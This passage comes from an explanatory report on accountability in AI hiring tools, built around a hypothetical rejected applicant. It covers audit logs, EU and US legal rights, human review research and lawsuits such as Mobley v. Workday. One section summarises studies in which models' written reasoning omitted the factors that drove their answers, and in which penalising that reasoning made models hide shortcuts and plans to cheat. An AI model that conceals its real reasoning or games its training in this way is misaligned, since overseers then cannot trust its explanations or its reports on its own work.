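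An exception could be switching off the filter for an afternoon, or letting an applicant recommended by a manager skip the cutoff. The entry should include who approved the exception, why, and when it ended. A pattern of exceptions can itself be evidence of discrimination, for example if the employer made them only for men.

The recruiter's action is easy to miss because it takes place in the employer's recruitment software, not the vendor's. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough on their own, since many serious failures come from how people delegate work to a system and oversee it. In this case, even a perfect log of the model's behaviour would not show that nobody opened Diallo's resume. The vendor and the haulage company need to use the same application number to connect their records.

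### Reconstructing a decision and replaying it

Reconstructing a decision means establishing from records what happened, while replaying it means running the same input through the same configured system again. With the entry above, an investigator could reconstruct Diallo's rejection even if the vendor had gone out of business, but replaying it would require a working copy of the system.

A log records only what happened, so an investigator must run the ranker again to find out what Diallo would have scored under another name or without her career gap.

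But a replay may not return 64, even at temperature zero. At that setting the model always picks the most probable next fragment of text, and the variation comes from the arithmetic used to calculate the probabilities. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of addition can affect a total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

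Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of these operations. The server also processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change how it groups the additions. Diallo's prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet. This usually makes no difference, but if two fragments are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order. Everything the model writes afterwards may then differ, because each fragment depends on the ones before it. If "64" and "72" were nearly tied, rounding could determine whether a recruiter saw her resume.

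Developers can fix the order of the arithmetic, which slows the model somewhat, but a vendor that rents a model usually can't. An investigator should therefore replay a decision many times, as Roy and colleagues did with their resumes. If 50 runs all gave Diallo between 62 and 65, the original score was probably typical. If they ranged from 58 to 74, her rejection was partly due to chance. A careful employer would want to know that before relying on a cutoff. The vendor must also log the original output when the model produces it, because a later run may not reproduce it.

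A decision cannot be replayed once the developer withdraws the model, unless someone else has a copy. Developers regularly retire old versions, and the model behind a general product name may change to a newer one from one month to the next. The vendor should therefore request a specific version where the developer offers one, and log which version produced each output. If a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are publicly available, the vendor can store them and run the model years later.

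A vendor that rents its model can prepare for the developer withdrawing it by running a fixed set of resumes, including name-swapped copies, through the old and new versions while both are available. The saved results can show whether the old model tended to penalise people like Diallo, though not what she would have scored under another name. The employer can also use them to reset its cutoff. The written agreement between vendor and developer under Article 25 is a good place to require advance notice of a withdrawal. Colorado's law requires developers to notify deployers of material updates, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

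### An audit trail for the whole system

Diallo's log entry refers to template 14 but doesn't record who approved that template or what tests it had passed. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that also includes such decisions, from choosing a model to handling complaints.

The audit trail records technical events, which come from software, and governance events, which come from people. Technical events include the start of a training run, an evaluation, a change of prompt or settings, and the activation of a guardrail. Governance events include approvals, such as for the release of a new version; waivers, which permit departures from the normal controls under stated conditions; and attestations, which are formal statements, for instance that an evaluation is complete. For each governance event, the trail records the person responsible, the reason, the scope and any supporting documents.

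Small pieces of code called emitters capture the technical events. A developer attaches them to existing tools, and they send a record in a standard format whenever an event occurs. Every record includes a time, an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so that records from different tools can be linked.

The records go into an append-only store, where users can add entries but are not supposed to change or delete any. An auditor interface lets an investigator check that the trail is intact, pick out the events for one deployment, compare two versions and export the evidence. In Diallo's case, the investigator could list every change made to the ranker before her application and see who authorised each one.

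The design also allows for companies that won't share their full logs. A model developer could publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, with the model version and a few other harmless details. The vendor's auditor could then confirm that the records match without seeing the developer's secrets. This would help with a ranker that three companies control, but only if the developer agrees to take part.

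Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version in Python. It includes emitters for training and live use, a command-line tool for approvals and waivers, and a function that checks the log. They supply a short example log and describe how a trail would help in two invented cases, the bank chatbot and an assistant that drafts medical notes. Their work shows that the pieces can be built and connected. They did not measure how much the logging slows a system down, try it in a working organisation, or test whether auditors reach better conclusions with it. They acknowledge that a busy system could generate millions of records, and leave it to future research to study how auditors use them.

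The Python version would also need the full text to be stored elsewhere before it could explain Diallo's score. For live requests, it stores the response time and a hash of the request and the response, with an optional short preview. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from a piece of text. If someone produces a copy of Diallo's resume, its hash can confirm whether it is the text that the model scored, but nobody can recover the resume from the hash.

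### How a hash chain reveals changes

Hashes also protect the order and content of the log. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard method designed so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. The following toy version uses numbers small enough to check by hand:

New hash = last three digits of (37 × previous hash + number in the entry)

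The chain starts from an agreed value, here 7. The first entry records the approval of prompt template 14, so its hash is 37 × 7 + 14 = 273. The second records the score of 64. Its hash is 165, the last three digits of 37 × 273 + 64 = 10,165. Suppose the vendor later changes that score to 74, so that the recruiter appears to have rejected someone who passed.

| Entry | Event | Number | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
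|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vendor approves template 14 | 14 | 273 | 273 |
| 2 | Model returns a score | 64, changed to 74 | 165 | 175 |
| 3 | Filter withholds no reasons | 0 | 105 | 475 |
| 4 | Recruiter rejects Diallo (action code 2) | 2 | 887 | 577 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at entry two. If the vendor replaces the stored 165 with 175, the mismatch moves to entry three, because that entry's hash of 105 depends on the old value.

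A vendor could also recompute all the later hashes, so that the altered chain ends in 577 and passes every internal check. Someone outside the vendor can catch this only if they already hold the original final hash, 887. The vendor could send its latest hash every night to the employer or to an independent timestamping service, which Ojewale and colleagues mention as an option for stronger protection. An outside copy is also needed to detect deletions from the end of the log, because if the vendor deletes entry four, the remaining three still form a valid chain.

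Even a chain with outside copies doesn't prove that its entries were true when the system wrote them. If faulty software recorded 64 when the model had returned 84, the chain would preserve the mistake. It also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because switching off the emitter for a weekend leaves no broken link. An auditor can test for gaps by comparing the log with other records. The haulage company received 212 applications, so the vendor's log should contain 212 scores for that vacancy.

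The chain also can't establish why the model gave a score. It can prove that the model returned the words "limited recent experience", but not that this was the real reason for the score.

### Personal data in the logs

A log detailed enough to reconstruct Diallo's rejection contains her name, work history, career gap and the voluntary work that hints at her origin. If companies kept such logs on every applicant for years, hackers would want to steal them and the companies might be tempted to reuse them. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise.

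Ojewale and colleagues advise companies to minimise personal data, prefer metadata to full text, and redact what remains. This advice is sensible for routine monitoring, but following it can destroy the evidence in a discrimination case. If the vendor strips out names and associations before storing a resume, no one can later test whether they affected the score. Deleting all records early protects applicants' privacy but also makes it harder for them to bring claims against the employer.

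Append-only logs also make it difficult to erase personal data. People can ask a company to erase their data, and the GDPR's exceptions for legal duties and legal claims apply only for a limited time. If the log is a hash chain, removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain.

Storing the personal data separately solves much of this. The chain would hold the event type, versions, times and a hash of Diallo's file, and the file would be kept in a restricted store. The company could then delete the file and the chain would remain valid. But a hash can reveal data that has few possible values. A ranker's whole-number score from 0 to 100 has only 101, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to append a long random number to the data before hashing, keep that number with the file, and delete both together.

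A reasonable policy would keep full files until the deadline for claims has passed, and longer if someone has complained. Few people should have access, and the system should log each time someone opens a file. The retention period would differ by country, which is inconvenient for vendors but easier to defend than a single worldwide period.

A log that shows whether anyone opened Diallo's resume also shows how many resumes each recruiter opens and how quickly. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs shouldn't become an excuse for monitoring workers. An employer can reduce that risk by allowing access to recruiters' records only for investigating a decision and by not using those records in performance reviews.

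## Reasons given to the person affected, and human review

Amina Diallo's rejection email gave no reason. The log entry that might contain one is on servers belonging to the vendor and the haulage company, and she can see it only if the law entitles her to request it. European law gives her several overlapping rights, and a pending American lawsuit may establish another.

### What a rejected applicant can ask for in the EU

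Suppose again that the company is in Lyon. Diallo's easiest option is to request a copy of the personal data it holds about her, which the GDPR normally requires the company to provide within a month. Personal data includes opinions about a person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an Irish accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. By the same logic, Diallo can ask for her score of 64 and the phrase "limited recent experience", whoever made the final decision. This data would not explain why the model returned them.

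The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Its recitals give online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The haulage company would argue that its recruiter rejected Diallo, so the decision wasn't solely automated.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. If the Court had accepted that argument, the agency would have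 owed her no explanation and the lender wouldn't have had one to give.

The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. In Diallo's case, the recruiter rejected all 174 applicants who scored below 70. The company could point out that the recruiter glanced at a few of their resumes and was free to advance anyone, but a court would probably give more weight to how she handled the applications than to the discretion she had. If the court agreed with Diallo, the company would also need a legal ground for automating the decision, such as Diallo's explicit consent. If it relied on consent or on the decision being necessary for a contract, it would have to let her contest the result before a person.

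*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had rated her credit too low. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every computational step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

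The credit agency had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. American courts have been more willing to accept secrecy, as Wisconsin's Supreme Court did in *State v. Loomis*. For Diallo, the European approach means the vendor couldn't keep everything about its prompt secret, though she might never read the prompt herself.

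Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of the system's output, even if a recruiter is involved. The decision must have affected the person significantly, and they must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

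Diallo was rejected too early to use Article 86. Because the article depends on a system's high-risk status, applicants probably can't rely on it for hiring tools before December 2027. Even then, an employer with an older, unchanged ranker could argue that the exemption for existing systems also covers the duty to explain. That duty falls on the haulage company, which has never seen the prompt. The company can describe its cutoff, but it depends on the vendor to explain how the ranker reached 64.

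### Kistler v. Eightfold and the US Fair Credit Reporting Act

US federal law gives private-sector applicants no general right to an explanation. The closest it comes is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, which regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, argue that the Act also covers Eightfold, which sells a hiring model.

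Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) describes a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, that ranks applicants by their predicted fit for a job. Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for senior product manager jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through pages with "eightfold.ai/careers" in the address. She got no interview, and she says nobody told her about a report or offered her a copy. These are allegations, and Eightfold disputes the central ones.

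If the FCRA applies, an employer must tell an applicant in a separate document that it may obtain a report on her, and get her permission, before obtaining it. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a description of her rights. She can also ask the reporting company for its sources and dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete, which the company must then investigate. Damages range from $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, which could add up to a large sum for a company that scores millions of people.

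The dispute is largely about where the information comes from and who uses it. The applicants allege that Eightfold adds data from public sources to what people submit, and they cite its privacy policy, which they say names LinkedIn and GitHub. Eightfold argues that it only makes software that employers use to analyse information for their own purposes, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company's July brief denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports. At this stage, the legal argument about software matters more than that denial, which may not help much because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes that the plaintiffs' plausible factual claims are true.

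In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that supported the applicants. It advised that a company could fall under the Act if it scored workers with data from sources other than the employer receiving the score, or collected people's data to train a scoring algorithm. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in May 2025, as FindLaw notes. A court can still adopt the reasoning, but the guidance no longer has the regulator's authority behind it.

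The applicants filed the case in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and it has since moved to federal court, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The latest reported filing is Eightfold's July brief. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the question as open on 1 October.

A win for Kistler might do little for an applicant like Diallo in the United States. The vendor's ranker used only Diallo's resume and the employer's requirements, so it seems closer to the software Eightfold describes than to the dossiers its opponents allege. The Act is also better at correcting facts than judgements. She could have a job she never held removed from a report, but to challenge a score of "2.5 out of 5" she would have to find a factual error behind it. She would at least see the report before she was rejected,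 while the employer could still change its mind.

### Why a model's written reason is weak evidence

When a language model ranks applicants and writes a reason for each score, it produces the reason as it produces all its text, by predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. Nothing in that process requires the model to use a record of how it arrived at the score. An employer that must explain a score could easily pass on the model's reason, but that reason may not describe how the score was produced.

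The prompt with Diallo's resume asks for a score and then a reason, so the model had already produced "64" when it began the explanation. The words "limited recent experience" therefore can't have caused the score. They are a plausible continuation of a text that contains her resume and a middling score. If someone had changed the 64 to 84 before the model continued, it would probably have produced a reason for 84.

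Asking for the reason before the score is better, because the score then depends partly on the reason. Many current models already write long reasoning before they answer. But the resume is still in the prompt, so a name or an association can affect the score directly and can also affect which strengths and weaknesses appear in the reasoning. A model might write "limited recent experience" about Diallo and "solid background" about Emily Clarke, then give each a score that fits the description.

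### How researchers test whether the stated reason is the real one

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard test. A researcher changes one factor in the input and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the factor influenced the answer, and the researcher then looks for it in the explanation. The result is a simple share:

Disclosure rate = cases in which the explanation mentions the factor ÷ cases in which the factor changed the answer

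For Diallo's ranker, a tester could replace "Senegalese women's association" with "local women's association" in several hundred resumes and run each version many times. If the change moves 40 resumes across the cutoff and the association appears in the explanations for two of them, the disclosure rate is 5%. Disclosure of the career gap would be harder to assess, because "limited recent experience" might be a euphemism for it. Testers have to decide in advance what counts as a mention.

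In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran such a test on two models that write out their reasoning. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

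Planted hints are artificial, and models often do better without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. A model that answers "yes" to both must have justified at least one answer badly. They found a consistent pattern of such contradictions in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model looks unreliable when tested with planted hints but nearly faultless on these question pairs. However, the paired questions can only catch reasons that contradict each other, and a ranker could mark down every Senegalese association without contradicting itself.

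Two studies tested models on hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models resumes along with realistic details about the employer. Interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models also inferred race from cues such as a candidate's college, and their written reasoning gave no sign of the resulting bias. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that proposes factors that might affect decisions, varies each one, and reports those that change decisions but that the model doesn't cite as justifications. Across six models and three tasks, including hiring, it found known biases, such as race and sex, and others that nobody had specified beforehand, such as fluency in Spanish and formality of writing.

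The strongest argument for trusting a model's written reasoning applies to difficult tasks. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, found that when a model can't solve a problem without working through it in text, it has difficulty hiding what it is doing from someone reading that text. Written reasoning can therefore help people spot an AI agent that is planning a complicated fraud. But a model can react to a job applicant's name without working through anything in text, so this finding gives little reason to trust written reasoning to reveal that reaction.

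Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make it less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise a model's written reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported a similar effect after deliberately penalising a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks.

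A hiring vendor that rents its model usually can't retrain it, but it could produce a similar result by rewriting the prompt until the explanations no longer mention career gaps or maternity. The scores may not have changed. Diallo's output filter has the same weakness, because it withholds a reason that refers to sex but leaves the score in place. A vendor would do better to count such references and investigate them as warnings than to remove them.

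### What an employer can say honestly

An employer can still give Diallo a useful explanation if each statement rests on something other than the model's account of itself. It could tell her which advertised requirements her resume met, what rule the company applied, and what change would have altered the result. The following version assumes that the vendor has kept the prompt and that the model is still available:

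| What the employer tells Diallo | How the employer knows |
|---|---|
| Your resume shows three years of bookkeeping, payroll experience and spreadsheet skills | Someone matched each requirement to a line in the resume |
| Software scored your resume 64; we read the 38 that scored 70 or more, and a person did not read yours | The log, the cutoff setting and the record of opened files |
| With the 14-month gap removed and everything else unchanged, the score was between 71 and 74 | The vendor ran the altered resume 50 times |

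The third statement is close to what the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It also gives Diallo information she could use in a discrimination claim, which is one reason an employer might prefer the model's vaguer phrase.

To find out what would have changed an applicant's score, the vendor has to run an altered resume through the model, because the model's own answer to that question may be wrong. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models to decide a case and then edit it just enough to reverse the decision. The models tended to make much larger edits than necessary. When pressed for the smallest possible edit, the models often made one too small to change the decision.

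Even a tested statement can mislead if the company leaves out other results. Two more years of experience might also have lifted Diallo above 70, and so might a different name. A company that reported only the experience would be telling the truth but hiding the most important fact. It should therefore test the same list of changes for everyone who asks, including the gap, the association and the name, and report every change that moves the score across the cutoff. Vendors may object that applicants will learn to game the ranker. This is a fair concern about quirks of wording, but applicants can't easily fake payroll experience, and the employer ought to know if closing a gap on paper is enough to pass.

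### What the law expects of the reviewer

Many laws rely on a person to catch the software's errors. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion.

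Most of these requirements concern what the system must allow a reviewer to do. The vendor could meet much of Article 14 with a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a button for overriding the score. Neither Article 14 nor the haulage company's own duty to assign a suitable reviewer specifies how many resumes she must open or how long she must spend on each.

A new California law requires more of the human reviewer, but only for existing employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), employers may not rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If they rely primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. Mills, writing before the bill was signed, gives the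 start date as 1 July 2027 and says workers would also receive a notice explaining what data was used and how to reach a human reviewer.

The word "corroborate" means that a reviewer needs evidence besides the score, and the recruiter who rejected a folder of unread resumes had none. If she had been dismissing 174 employees in California in 2028, she would have broken the law. Legislative bargaining left job applicants without the same protection. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have required employers to notify applicants as well as employees that they were using AI. Newsom objected to the bill's "overly broad restrictions". Colorado's law, by contrast, will offer human review to rejected applicants from January 2027.

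### When reviewers pass bias on

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how people respond to biased AI recommendations. They recruited 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, ranging from high to low status. In each round, participants saw five resumes and picked three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them White and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. Their names and affinity group memberships signalled their race. The fifth candidate was unqualified and was included to disguise the purpose of the study. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control which group the recommendations favoured and how strongly.

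Across 1,526 of these choices, participants with no AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, selected White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured either group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases where the bias was severe. Some followed biased recommendations even though they rated them as poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

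The participants weren't necessarily recruiters, and nobody's career depended on their choices. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, partly addressed this concern with an experiment on hiring and lending involving 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. In later interviews and workshops, participants often put their company's interests ahead of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the system.

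A written reason can make people defer more to a model's recommendation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI recommendations on tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, sometimes with explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Similarly, if the reason given for Diallo's score was "limited recent experience", a recruiter checking the score against the resume might find the gap and agree without asking whether the job required recent experience.

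### When reviewers correct it

The most encouraging evidence for human review comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A statistical tool gives each report a risk score. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions and found that following the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and White children were investigated, compared with 9% in the workers' actual decisions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined a period when a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault.

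Unlike Diallo's recruiter, these workers considered reports one by one, with the details of each call and access to the family's history, so they had grounds for disagreeing with a number. In interviews, they described adjusting for information they knew the tool lacked. Wilson's participants had resumes to read, but the candidates were equally qualified by design, so the resumes gave them no reason to overrule the AI. The study may therefore overstate how readily people would follow a biased system that recommends someone visibly worse. In real hiring, though, many candidates near a cutoff are hard to separate, and those are the cases where a small bias decides the outcome.

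The choice of which files to review matters as much as how carefully the reviewer reads them. A recruiter who reads only the 38 resumes above the cutoff can remove people the ranker overrated, but she can't find anyone it wrongly rejected. Reading the other 174 at two minutes each would take almost six hours, which removes much of the reason for buying the software. Reading a random sample of them takes less time, and if the ranker had wrongly rejected a tenth of the 174, a sample of 30 would include at least one of those people about 96% of the time.

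The recruiter can only catch a mistake she recognises, so she should judge the sampled resumes before seeing the score or the written reason, with names hidden where possible. Mixing in some resumes from above the cutoff could keep her from knowing which ones the ranker rejected. If she would have interviewed several of the rejected applicants, the employer should suspend the cutoff and read the rest of the rejected resumes. She still couldn't tell from 30 resumes whether the ranker treats women with employment gaps worse than men with employment gaps, since the sample might contain only two or three of each.

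## Who audits these systems, and what they are allowed to see

Amina Diallo can't compare the ranker's scores for many applicants or run altered resumes through it. Who could run these tests for her depends on where she applied and whether anyone has sued.

| | New York City's Local Law 144 | EU AI Act | US lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An auditor whom the employer or vendor hires | The provider, and an authority if it decides to look | The claimants' experts |
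| What they see | Whatever the client supplies | For authorities: documents, data and sometimes source code | Whatever the court makes others hand over |
| What the public sees | Impact ratios | A database entry | Court filings, unless sealed |
| What follows a bad result | Nothing under this law | Orders to fix or withdraw the product, and fines | Damages or a court order |

### New York City's published audits

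Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must tell applicants about the tool and publish its impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could use the figure in a discrimination claim.

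The published ratio may not describe who advances. For tools that give scores, the ratio under the city's rules compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, whatever cutoff the employer uses. Suppose the haulage company is in Brooklyn, half of its 212 applicants are women and half are men, and 53 women and 53 men score above the median. The published ratio is 1. If 16 women and 22 men reach the company's cutoff of 70, the ratio at that cutoff is 0.73.

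The rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as a case study. An audit can leave out a particular period of past data, as long as the employer discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data requirements and data reliability among the problems they encountered. They work for Eticas, an audit firm that built software for complying with the law.

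Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants under New York City's Local Law 144. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The remaining employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means relying on the score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own use meets this definition, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it.

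The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to tell them apart. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the department had missed, while the department had found one. The Comptroller also criticised misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of published audits. Complaints are a poor way to find breaches, because an applicant who never learns that software scored her won't know to complain.

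Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day counts as a separate violation (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). A year of unlawful use could cost almost $550,000. But the city has seldom imposed these fines, and an employer with a bad ratio has to weigh that risk against publishing evidence that could be used in a lawsuit. The few published audits may therefore show better ratios than the tools in use have overall.

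Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. In late November 2026, Mills described closer scrutiny as still to come. Better enforcement would produce more published ratios but wouldn't oblige anyone to act on them.

### Self-assessment in the EU

Most providers of systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act assess their own products. Article 43 requires an outside certifier, called a notified body, only for some biometric systems. Once the high-risk duties apply, a vendor like Diallo's would check its quality management procedures, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that it had built the product as documented. Nobody else has to read the technical documentation before the first sale, and the public database where the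 vendor registers the product doesn't include that documentation.

Once a system is on the market, Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including equality law, can obtain documents kept under the Act. If the documents don't show whether someone's rights were infringed, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

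An authority would learn less from the source code of Diallo's ranker than from that of an older scoring tool. The vendor's code contains the prompt and the output filter, but the preference for recent experience came from another company's model. The authority would probably learn more by running a few thousand test resumes through the ranker.

Legislators chose self-assessment partly because outside certifiers had little experience with these systems. The provider knows its product best, and a certifier might take months to approve a prompt that the provider rewrites every few weeks. A shortage of qualified certifiers could also delay the whole market. The EU already lets manufacturers of many ordinary products declare their own compliance. An AI provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever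 is lower).

The comparison with ordinary products is limited because faults in a hiring system are harder to notice. Someone who gets a shock from a faulty kettle can report it to the authority, but an applicant rejected by a faulty ranking system gets a routine email and may not know that anything went wrong. The vendor also chooses its own tests, so its system can pass without being checked for the relevant faults. New York's experience suggests that an authority that waits for complaints will miss most problems.

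An authority could pick registered rankers at random, read their files and run its own resumes through them. This would cost far less than certifying every product and give every vendor a reason to test honestly, but national authorities would need staff who can do the work. If self-assessment works badly, Article 43 allows the Commission to require assessment by notified bodies for hiring and other listed uses without a new law.

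### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's recruiting software and was rejected for all of them. Some rejections came outside business hours and within an hour of his application, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

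Workday replied that it only sells software. The federal discrimination statutes apply to employers, their agents and employment agencies, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 because it didn't show that Workday was any of these. Mobley filed a new version, and in July 2024 Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it doesn't find workers for employers, and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. But she accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent, since its customers had allegedly let it reject applicants, which is traditionally part of an employer's role in hiring.

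Lin relied on the allegations about what the software does, which she described as recommending some candidates and rejecting others rather than "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth." Diallo's ranker would fit that description well, because it favors recent experience even though nobody requested that preference. The agent theory also makes such claims practical. Without it, Mobley would have had to sue more than 100 employers, each of which could say that it didn't know how the scoring worked.

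In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers applicants aged 40 and over since September 2020. Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants' qualifications vary. Lin answered that everyone in the group faced the same central issue, whether the recommendation system disadvantages people over 40. She also addressed the objection that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, replying that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. The standard at this stage is low, and the order mainly let the lawyers notify potential members.

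The 2026 rulings mostly favoured the applicants:

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute |
| 29 May | Workday need not hand over its bias tests or its customers' applicant data |
| 22 June | Claims under California law can proceed, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its California headquarters |
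| Early July | Workday may not appeal the March ruling before the case ends |

On the California claims, Lin held that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. The applicants therefore don't first have to prove that each employer broke the law, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The applicants had also added, without permission, a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff, and Lin struck it out.

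The applicants' own lawyers have caused some of the delay. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin wrote in January 2026 that evidence indicated the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". They appeared not to have opened entire volumes of Workday's documents for months.

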